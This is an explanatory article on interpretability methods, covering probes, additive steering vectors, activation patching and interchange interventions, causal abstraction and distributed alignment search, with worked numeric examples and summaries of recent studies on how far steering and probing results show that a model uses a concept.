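# Interchange interventions, causal abstraction and additive steering as evidence that a model computes with a concept

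## What is being claimed, and three ways to edit a model's internal state

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers in this field often ask whether a language model computes with a given concept, for example whether it works out which country a city is in and then relies on that when it answers. They mostly investigate this by changing some of the internal numbers while the model runs and watching the output. In additive steering, they add a fixed vector that stands for the concept. In an interchange intervention, they copy numbers from the run on one input into the run on another. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such copying justifies the claim that a network implements a stated algorithm.

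### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long. That vector is the activation, or internal state, at that site. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all work on one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update at layer l. In shorter symbols, and without a rescaling step that they also leave out, it is

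h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of attention, which moves information between token positions, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position. The state at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the components so far have added. Whatever one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a state can contain a lot of information that no later component uses. Later components all read from the same sum, so altering the vector at one layer alters the input to everything that follows.

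### Readable and used

The easiest way to look for a concept in an activation is to train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts the concept from the activation. The model itself stays fixed during this training. If the probe does well on new inputs, the concept can be read from the activation at that site. This doesn't show that the model uses the concept, because the experimenter built the probe and the model may contain nothing that does what the probe does. Under Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activations represents something for a task only if the system uses the information in it to perform that task.

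In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested probes on a property they knew in advance was useless for the model's task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still predicted tense from these encoders' representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probe accuracy was almost the same for encoders trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only 60% to 63% when the encoders started from random word vectors.

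A more direct test is to delete the information and measure how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated the procedure until no new linear probe could do appreciably better than guessing. Probes had identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet after that information was deleted, word-prediction accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before, in a test that leaves the target word in the input. Deleting fine-grained part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from removing so many directions, regardless of what they encoded, because the procedure removed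 585 and removing 585 random ones lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer persists in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked these directions once by how closely each lined up with a truth probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to it. The top directions in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting 16 directions common to both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped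 27%. Deleting directions that ranked highly only on the probe measure flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that the standard linear classifier projects activations onto Σ⁻¹Δμ, while the classes differ along Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance of activations within a class. A good probe may therefore put weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept on its own, because subtracting it cancels noise in another coordinate.

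A model may also use information that probes read poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could read the total only weakly from the parts of the state that belong to the objects, yet patching those parts could flip the model's answer. In the final layers, the total was easy to read from the same parts, but they no longer seemed to affect the answer.

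Deletion can also mislead. Removing the one direction a probe found does not erase the concept, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) stresses, so behaviour that survives may rely on what remains of it. In a subtler case, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Nesting depth could be decoded, but deleting its directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder variants of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one. However, edits inside the attention mechanism showed that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so the null result from deleting them applies only to where and how they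 were deleted.

### Three claims

Suppose an experimenter edits a state and the output changes. The result might support any of three claims, in rising order of strength.

The weakest claim is one of control, that adding some direction at some site changes behaviour in an intended way. This shows how the model responds to an outside intervention. The model may never produce such a change itself, and other directions may work as well. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one.

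A more demanding claim, about location, is that the state at a given site carries the difference between two inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a state from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run turns "Paris" into "Rome", then that state carries enough of the difference to change the answer. This result doesn't establish what the state carries, which could be the city, the country, the identity of the building, or the word "Rome" ready for output.

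The strongest claim is that a part of the state plays the role of a named variable in an algorithm. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, where researchers developed much of this method, explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm has S = 4 and returns 9. On (4, 5, 6), it has S = 9 and returns 15. If the S from the second input replaces the S in the first calculation, the algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. If part of the network plays the role of S, copying that part's values from the second run into the first should make the network return 14 too.

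Neither input gives 14 by itself. If the copy transferred the whole answer, the output would be 15, and if it changed nothing relevant, the output would be 9. A claim about an internal state's role therefore implies a particular output for every pair of inputs, and it can fail on many of them. Causal abstraction defines this requirement exactly.

### The three edits as formulas

Write h for the activation at the chosen site. Steering replaces it by

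h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and α a strength that the experimenter picks. A common choice for v is the difference of means, the average activation on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it. The same αv goes in whatever the input, and it moves everything that v overlaps with. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model's compliance and its factual agreement occupied distinct subspaces of its activations, but a simple additive edit computed from the two together could not target one of them alone.

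The other two edits need two inputs. The base input is the one whose run the experimenter edits, with activation h_b at the site, and the source input supplies the copied values, with activation h_s. Whole-state patching simply puts

h_s in place of h_b

and lets the rest of the run go on. No training is involved and there is no direction or strength to choose, only the site and the pair of inputs. The choice of pair matters a good deal. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inputs that differ in the relevant information and as little as possible otherwise, along with control patches of unrelated states.

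Subspace interchange copies only part of the activation:

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length one, and together they span the chosen subspace. Multiplying by Pᵀ measures how far the two states differ along each column, and multiplying by P turns those measurements back into a vector. The base state thus takes on the source's value along the chosen directions and keeps its own value along all others. If P has as many columns as the state has dimensions, PPᵀ changes nothing and the formula reduces to whole-state patching. With a single column p it becomes

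h_b + (p·h_s − p·h_b)p

which has the same form as steering, with v = p and α = p·h_s − p·h_b. So a subspace interchange is an addition as well. The difference is that two real inputs set its size and sign. Exchange base and source, and the sign flips. Pick two inputs that agree along p, and the edit does nothing at all. The experimenter still chooses the direction, or has an optimiser find it (distributed alignment search does this), but cannot turn up the strength until something happens.

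In the appendix to its post, the Stanford AI Lab describes interchange as the special case of intervention in which the inserted values are ones the network produces on some actual input. Combining them with the rest of the base state may still create a state that no input ever produces. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives one formal definition of intervention that covers all three edits and most other methods in the field.

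### An example with three numbers

Suppose a state has three coordinates, and the rest of the network computes the score 2h₁ + 3h₂, so h₃ does not affect the score. The base state is (−1, 0, 4), which scores −2. The source state is (1, 0, 2), which scores +2.

| Edit to the base run | Resulting state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, 4) | −2 |
| Copy the whole source state | (1, 0, 2) | +2 |
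| Copy coordinate 1 | (1, 0, 4) | +2 |
| Copy coordinate 2 | (−1, 0, 4) | −2 |
| Copy coordinate 3 | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 |
| Steer by 2 along coordinate 2 | (−1, 2, 4) | +4 |

A probe could use coordinate 3 to tell the two inputs apart without error, but copying it from one run into the other doesn't change the score, so the model isn't using it. Coordinate 1 accounts for the whole difference in score between the runs.

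Coordinate 2 has the largest weight in the score, but it is zero on both inputs, so the network doesn't use it to tell them apart. If it is zero on all normal inputs, it is a dormant direction, meaning one that can affect the output but does not vary in ordinary use. Interchange along it does nothing because there is no difference to copy. Steering along it raises the score from −2 to +4, past the source's +2. Someone who saw only that increase might well conclude that coordinate 2 holds the concept, but the increase shows only that coordinate 2 can control the score.

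Steering doesn't have to use such a direction. With one input in each class, the difference of means is (2, 0, −2), which is zero in coordinate 2, and adding it to the base state reproduces the whole-state patch exactly. But adding the same vector to the source state gives (3, 0, 0) and a score of +6, neither of which occurs on either input. Copying coordinate 1 from the base state into the source state instead gives (−1, 0, 2) and a score of −2, as expected if coordinate 1 plays the role of a variable that is −1 on the base input and +1 on the source input.

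### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl, a pioneer of modern causal inference, sorts causal questions onto the three rungs of a ladder. Association concerns which things occur together in observed data, intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example. Evidence of association, such as a probe's accuracy, supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer. Evidence from intervention supports the claim that changing the layer's state changes refusal under the tested conditions, but leaves open whether that layer is the mechanism of refusal. Counterfactual evidence supports the claim that, in a single run on a given prompt, a particular change to the layer's state would have produced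 a refusal.

In their scheme, steering, whole-state patching and subspace interchange are all on the ladder's intervention rung, so the ladder separates them from probing but does not rank them against each other. They can be ranked by how easily a result could have gone against the hypothesis. A steering experiment predicts that behaviour will shift in some direction, and the researcher can adjust the strength until it does. A test against the adding algorithm is stricter because it predicts a specific output, 14.

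Interchange arguably belongs on the top rung, with counterfactuals. A trained network is usually deterministic and open to complete inspection, so rerunning it on the same prompt with one state changed shows exactly what that change does in that run. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also needs a structural model of what stays fixed, and that interchange tests measure a regularity across pairs of inputs. Their reply seems too strict for raw activations but is fair for concepts, because "had the model taken the statement to be true" does not specify a vector until someone has defended a mapping from the concept to the state.

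Papers are often worded more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a reading at least one rung above the evidence, typically because it described a patching result as "the circuit" or used "encodes" for a probe result. Excusing conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47%, and the models agreed only moderately with one another. This mistake is easy to make, and an appendix to the same article cites amnesic probing as evidence that removing part-of-speech information barely affected BERT's word prediction, although Elazar and colleagues had recorded a drop to 12.3% for the fine-grained tags.

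## Adding a trait vector: different directions, the same behaviour

Adding a single steering vector to a chat model's activations often makes its replies more polite. The method takes little compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But its success is doubtful grounds for calling the vector "the politeness direction", as researchers readily do, or for concluding that the model has an internal representation of politeness.

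### The recipe

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steer politeness and four other traits in the usual way. For each trait they write 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. In one politeness pair, the first prompt asks for a diplomatic response to a colleague's criticism and the second for a blunt reply to a critic. They run both prompts, take the activation at the final token of each, subtract, and average over the pairs:

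v = (1/50) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

The vector v is the difference of means. Researchers then add αv to the activation while the model runs on new prompts, and a separate classifier rates the politeness of each reply from 0 to 1.

Several choices in this method are conventions. Venkatesh and Kurapath steer at the middle layer, which is layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They try strengths (α) from 0 to 3. Much larger values tend to degrade the text, so in practice people raise α until the behaviour changes and stop before the replies become incoherent. The number of pairs also matters. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that, for most of them, about 150 pairs gave nearly the same direction as 500.

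One of the formality prompt pairs contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The two differ in medium and addressee as well as formality. Whatever differs consistently across the pairs ends up in v, whether or not it belongs to the trait.

If the politeness ratings rise with α, the experiment has shown that adding v at this layer makes replies more polite. That is enough for someone who only wants to control how polite the replies are. But calling v the model's own politeness direction would require showing, at least, that other directions don't have the same effect.

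### How many vectors would do?

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations single it out. Venkatesh and Kurapath ask whether the outputs of a steered model can single out v, and they answer no. Their argument concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For small edits these respond roughly linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

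Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate. If a non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for any number β, so v + βv₀ has the same effect on every logit as v, to this approximation. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space, which has dimension d − r, where d is the length of the activation and r is the rank of J. Whenever r is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions therefore have the same effect on the logits, to the same approximation. Coordinate 3 in the earlier three-number example was a direction in the null space.

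The algebra is sound, but its premise needs checking. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so J could have full rank, and then its null space would contain nothing but zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt would need to have none on the others. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank, which ignores negligible directions, is low. As evidence they collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably. At the three layers they examined, they found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. (They put the null share at about 94% and 86%, but 57 out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% and 139 out of 2,048 would leave 93.2%.)

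This count is based on the variation of activations, which shows which directions ordinary inputs use, when it should be based on the Jacobian, which shows which directions the rest of the network responds to. A dormant direction has no variation but may still have a large effect. Also, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, however large the space. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the two spaces coincide, and rely on their steering experiments instead.

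In the main experiment, they added a random perpendicular vector of length one to v and compared replies on 100 new prompts with those under v alone. They measured the difference by Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also repeated the test with 50 random directions per trait. They then computed a second vector for each trait, the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most), and compared its effects with those of the difference of means. The cosine in the table is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

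| Trait | Model | Average d, 10 random additions | Average size of d, 50 random additions | Cosine between the two methods' vectors | d between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Llama | 0.06 | 0.12 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| Formality | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.12 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Politeness | Llama | 0.16 | 0.24 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Politeness | Qwen | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.54 | +0.19 |
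| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.29 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.09 | 0.11 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | Llama | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 0.16 | 0.12 | +0.24 | −0.02 |

Random additions mostly left the ratings where they were at strengths from 0 to 3, but there were exceptions. With 50 directions, the average exceeded the 0.2 threshold for politeness in Llama and for sentiment in both models. A version of the main test with five random additions gave 0.206 for sentiment in Qwen. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the topic and genre of the prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is between a medium and a large difference by Cohen's convention. Oddly, this happened on the prompts most like those that had produced v. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values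 to noisy classifiers for abstract traits.

The output can change even when the rating stays steady. An appendix compares the logits directly, this time with perpendicular vectors as long as v. For politeness in Qwen, steering with v shifted the logits by a distance of 53.1, and adding the perpendicular vector shifted them by another 53.0. In Llama the two distances were 116.9 and 98.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.41 lengths apart, so the replacement changes the activation more than the addition does. A network equally sensitive in every direction should give a ratio near 0.71. Qwen's ratios are close to that, from 0.67 to 0.73, while Llama's range from 0.47 to 0.68 and are more consistent with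 Venkatesh and Kurapath's interpretation.

So the experiment supports only the claim that many vectors get the same trait rating while changing the output in other ways, which is weaker than the proposition. Because v + v₀ still contains all of v, steering that works after the random addition is evidence of robustness to noise, but it doesn't establish that there is a real alternative to v.

The comparison of extraction methods comes closer to a real alternative. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama are 123 degrees apart, and the ratings they produce differ by a d of only 0.19. This result is still not conclusive. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary (its negative fits the data equally well), and equal ratings are informative only if both vectors moved the rating away from its unsteered level. Comparing the two vectors with each other cannot show whether they did.

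Braun reached a similar result with a different method, writing the training prompts in seven ways, with or without an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer at the end. For the same behaviour, these prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Together, these results are good evidence that a behaviour has no unique steering vector, though the strict mathematical version of this claim remains unproven for real models.

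Steering vectors that point in different directions may act through largely the same connections in the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, obtained vectors for refusal (declining harmful requests) by difference of means and by two kinds of training. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced each vector's circuit, meaning the subset of connections between later components that carries the steering effect to the output. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector's circuit also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10% of the effect.

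Non-unique steering vectors therefore need not imply separate mechanisms, since several directions at one layer may feed a single mechanism in later layers. The vectors for refusal could all act through the same components even if no single one of them is the model's representation of refusal. However, random circuits are a weak comparison, because any effective vector at that layer might act through much the same components. A circuit for steering an unrelated trait would be a better one.

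Venkatesh and Kurapath extend their conclusion to every method that checks claims about internal states using outputs alone. Whole-state patching avoids this particular problem because it involves no choice of direction. Subspace interchange avoids it only partly, because if later layers ignore some direction, an experimenter can add it to the subspace without changing any output.

### Detecting a concept and promoting it

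Difference-of-means steering assumes that the direction that distinguishes polite from blunt text also makes text politer. Probing research had already shown that a direction that detects a trait may have no effect on the model's output. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that such a direction can also have the opposite effect.

They worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each head's output. They measured how well each vector detected the concept by its AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random text without it. They then steered one head at a time, at more than 40 strengths, both positive and negative, and looked for vectors that detected the concept well but suppressed it when added.

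They tested corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness, each in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and found inverted vectors in all 15 combinations. They selected three from each combination and retested these 45 on new questions. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose. Because the search targeted inverted vectors, the 45 cases show that they exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

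A head whose output rises with a concept might suppress that concept, much as an air conditioner runs most on hot days. That would produce the inversion, but Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. They did find that adding an ordinary vector pushed heads in later layers towards the states they have when the concept is present, while adding an inverted one pushed them towards the states they have when it is absent. The average of this response distinguished the two kinds of vector with 81% accuracy, before the model had generated a word.

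Inference-Time Intervention is an established method that steers the heads which best detect a concept. Reversing the sign of the vector for heads with a negative response improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three failures were all in Qwen. Some of the inconsistency in earlier steering results may therefore come from adding vectors with the wrong sign.

### When steering fails

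Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which it backfired on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Braun found two features of the activations that predict how reliably steering works. When the differences h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) for individual training pairs point in similar directions, their average describes each of them well, and steering has larger and more reliable effects. If the differences scatter, the average may describe none of them. Behaviours were also easier to steer when the activations for the two answers formed distinct clusters along v.

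Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one model and don't rule out that the scattered datasets mix several behaviours under one name.

Clean separation isn't enough for steering to work either. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B that classified with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but found that steering at the early layers had no effect. Success was predicted by whether the concept lined up with the model's output. To measure this, Billa took the activation at an intermediate layer, applied the matrix that normally converts the final activation into logits, and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's highest score at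 any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it dropped to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

Billa tried to make two models answer "Paris" where the right answer was London, and steering at the middle layer, the customary choice, failed in both. In Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model said Big Ben was in the heart of Paris. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13. The middle layer isn't always a bad choice, since Billa found refusal well separated there in a small Llama model.

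Billa's explanation of why steering succeeds makes those successes weaker evidence of a concept. Near the output, the final conversion to logits is roughly additive, so adding a vector to the activation adds that vector's own logits to the model's. Steering works when those logits favour the target word. Such a vector may simply make the model answer "Paris", without involving whatever the model uses to work out where Big Ben is. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because adding a fixed vector may fail to steer the model even when the computation depends on the concept, if later layers have yet to transform it.

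### Directions that never vary

Geiger and colleagues give a more general reason for distinguishing control from explanation. They argue that a successful interchange analysis also teaches the experimenter how to control the network, because copying in a different value changes the behaviour predictably. But being able to control a network by steering doesn't mean an interchange analysis would succeed, because steering can push an activation outside the range that any input produces, and may even act on a part of the state that has the same value for every input.

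The three-number example contained a dormant direction of this kind. In general, let p be a unit vector for which p·h equals the same constant c on every input. An interchange along p then changes nothing, because it replaces c with c. But steering by αp moves the value from c to c + α, and the output may change greatly if later layers are sensitive to p.

The strength of this objection depends on how the steering vector was made. A difference of means has no component along a dormant direction, since both averages equal c there. It can still go wrong at large strengths, by pushing activations along an ordinary direction beyond their usual range. A vector found by gradient descent is more likely to have a dormant component, because training rewards any component that changes the output.

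Some edits fall between steering and interchange. A vision-language study from February 2026 scales its edit by the projection of the activation h on a chosen direction p. In its simplest form, such an edit adds α(p·h)p. Its size depends on the input, as in an interchange, but there is no source input, and the experimenter still sets the multiplier α. If p·h is zero on every input, the edit does nothing, and if p·h is a nonzero constant c, the edit is ordinary steering with strength αc.

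Geiger and colleagues also defend steering. Causal abstraction requires a map, which they call ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the high-level model. A researcher could define ω on additive edits instead of interchanges, mapping "add 2v at layer 16" to "set politeness to high" and "subtract 2v" to "set politeness to low". If the network's replies under each edit match those of the high-level model, the steering result formally qualifies as causal abstraction.

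The abstraction describes the network only under those edits. It has a politeness variable and specifies what happens when someone changes it, but not what sets it on an ordinary prompt, or whether anything does. The same abstraction could fit a network that computes how polite to be and one that merely has a direction along which edits change its politeness. Geiger and colleagues accept this limitation. They hold that an analysis that leaves interchanges out of ω will fail to uncover how the network reasons, though it may uncover how to control that reasoning.

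### From a control to a variable

Joshi and colleagues use steering as a case study of claims that go beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that the distribution of outputs varies with α when the experimenter adds αv. The usual conclusion is that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable", which requires v to correspond to an internal variable that the model uses to compute its output. They see three ways this requirement could fail. The vector may mix several concepts, it may be one of many that work, or it may act through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. The formality prompts, the differing refusal vectors and the dormant directions illustrate these in turn.

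They ask for three further kinds of evidence. First, the vector should transfer to other distributions of inputs, so a politeness vector made from prompts about workplace criticism should also work on letters to customers. Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests with new topics and genres don't quite show this, because they compared v with altered versions of v rather than with an unsteered model. Second, the effect should be specific, confined to a limited subspace, so that making replies politer doesn't also change the facts in them. Third, there should ideally be a causal abstraction in which interventions on v combine properly with the rest of the model's computation.

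The first two requirements make a vector more useful and more credible, but a dormant direction could meet both. Adding it might make replies on every topic politer without changing their content, even if the model never uses that direction itself. The third requirement is harder to meet by accident. Suppose the high-level model has a politeness variable, either high or low, that is determined by the request and sets the tone of the reply. Setting the variable to high should make a blunt run polite and leave an already polite run unchanged. Adding αv moves both runs by the same amount, so it may well overshoot on the polite run. Interchanges between polite and blunt runs would test the prediction directly.

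## A small equality task: testing a network against an algorithm

Politeness is a poor place to learn how the stricter test works, because nobody has an agreed algorithm for being polite. Researchers developed the test on puzzles whose algorithms fit on one line. A standard example is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does:

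(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study reasoning about relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts that some researchers have argued these tasks require a symbolic architecture. Neural networks can learn them with ordinary training, but this doesn't show whether a trained network gets its answers by working out the two relations.

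### One interchange by hand

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ and Y₂, and an output Z:

Y₁ = (x₁ = x₂)

Y₂ = (x₃ = x₄)

Z = (Y₁ = Y₂)

This is the high-level model. A network could answer every input correctly without containing anything that corresponds to Y₁ or Y₂, so its accuracy on the task is no evidence for them. An interchange does provide evidence, as in the following example from Geiger and colleagues, who use shapes as the objects.

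| Run of the algorithm | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y₂ copied from the source | True | True | True |

To test the hypothesis that four particular neurons play the role of Y₂, the experimenter copies their values from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts True, so an output of True counts for the hypothesis and an output of False counts against it. The network would return False if the copy had no effect or if it transferred the source's final answer.

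A single output of True is still weak evidence, because with only two possible answers, an edit that scrambled the state would sometimes give the right one. Pairs in which base and source agree on Y₂ are a weaker test, because the algorithm predicts no change and an edit that does nothing passes.

Passing the test cannot show whether the four neurons hold the relation between the third and fourth objects or only the objects themselves. Suppose they store the two objects and the network has not yet compared them. Copying the neurons' values then turns the base into pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle, for which the answer is again True. In this algorithm x₃ and x₄ affect the answer only through Y₂, so copying both objects gives the same answer as copying their relation for every pair of inputs.

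### From one swap to causal abstraction

To state the general requirement, the experimenter first needs an alignment. This assigns each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network, ignores whatever is left over, and supplies a function τ that translates the state of each part into a value of its variable. Write N for the network and H for the algorithm. H is a constructive causal abstraction of N under that alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

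τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

To compute the left side, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate first and then run the algorithm with the matching edit. The two sides must always agree.

For the intermediate variables, τ must translate the state that each input produces into the value that the variable has on that input. States that no input produces at that site have no translation, which is why the test relies on interchanges. If two inputs produce the same state but differ in Y₂, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails.

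Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy this definition, with four neurons for each relation. Each of the four input positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. This gives 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both from separate sources. They used a program to check every case and found that the network and algorithm always agree.

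When a trained network's objects are vectors of real numbers, it is impossible to check every case. Researchers therefore test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchanges after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When base and source are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab post notes that a model can have perfect accuracy on the task but imperfect IIA.

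A sampled IIA is an estimate, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach an error margin to it. With n independent tests, the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence that is about 1 percentage point for 19,200 tests and 17 points for 64. Even 19,200 passes in a row would leave room for a failure rate of about 1 in 6,400. The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixed n beforehand, and didn't stop when the score looked good.

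The margin applies only to inputs and swaps drawn in the same way as the sample. For example, Asiaee considers swapping each variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The 0.5 version edits far more of the state at once, so a network might do well on one version and badly on the other. A perfect score on a sample therefore supports causal abstraction only for the kinds of inputs and swaps that the experimenter sampled.

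### Distributed alignment search

Looking for variables in groups of neurons often fails, for a reason that a two-neuron network makes clear. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for True and 0 for False:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

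The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose h₁ corresponds to x₁, the base is (0, 1), and the source is (1, 1). Copying x₁ from the source in the algorithm gives "True and True", so the prediction is True. In the network, copying the source's h₁ of 0.60 and keeping the base's h₂ of 0.94 gives a sum of 1.54, so the network answers False.

But the two equations just rotate (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates (h₁, h₂) back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is True. The network does have a part that plays the role of x₁, but it is a direction across both neurons.

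Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training:

1. The experimenter picks a site and a number of dimensions k for each variable, and freezes the network's weights.
2. An orthogonal matrix R, random at first, rotates the base state and the source state without stretching them.
3. The source's first k rotated coordinates replace the base's, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back.
4. The network finishes its run. A loss function compares its output with the algorithm's answer for that swap, and gradient descent adjusts R and nothing else. (The choice of loss affects which directions the search finds.)
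5. The experimenter fixes R and measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Once R is fixed, this is the subspace interchange described earlier, with the first k rows of R as the chosen directions. Here, though, an optimiser has selected those directions to make the hypothesis hold, so the test on new pairs is essential.

### Does a trained network compute the relations?

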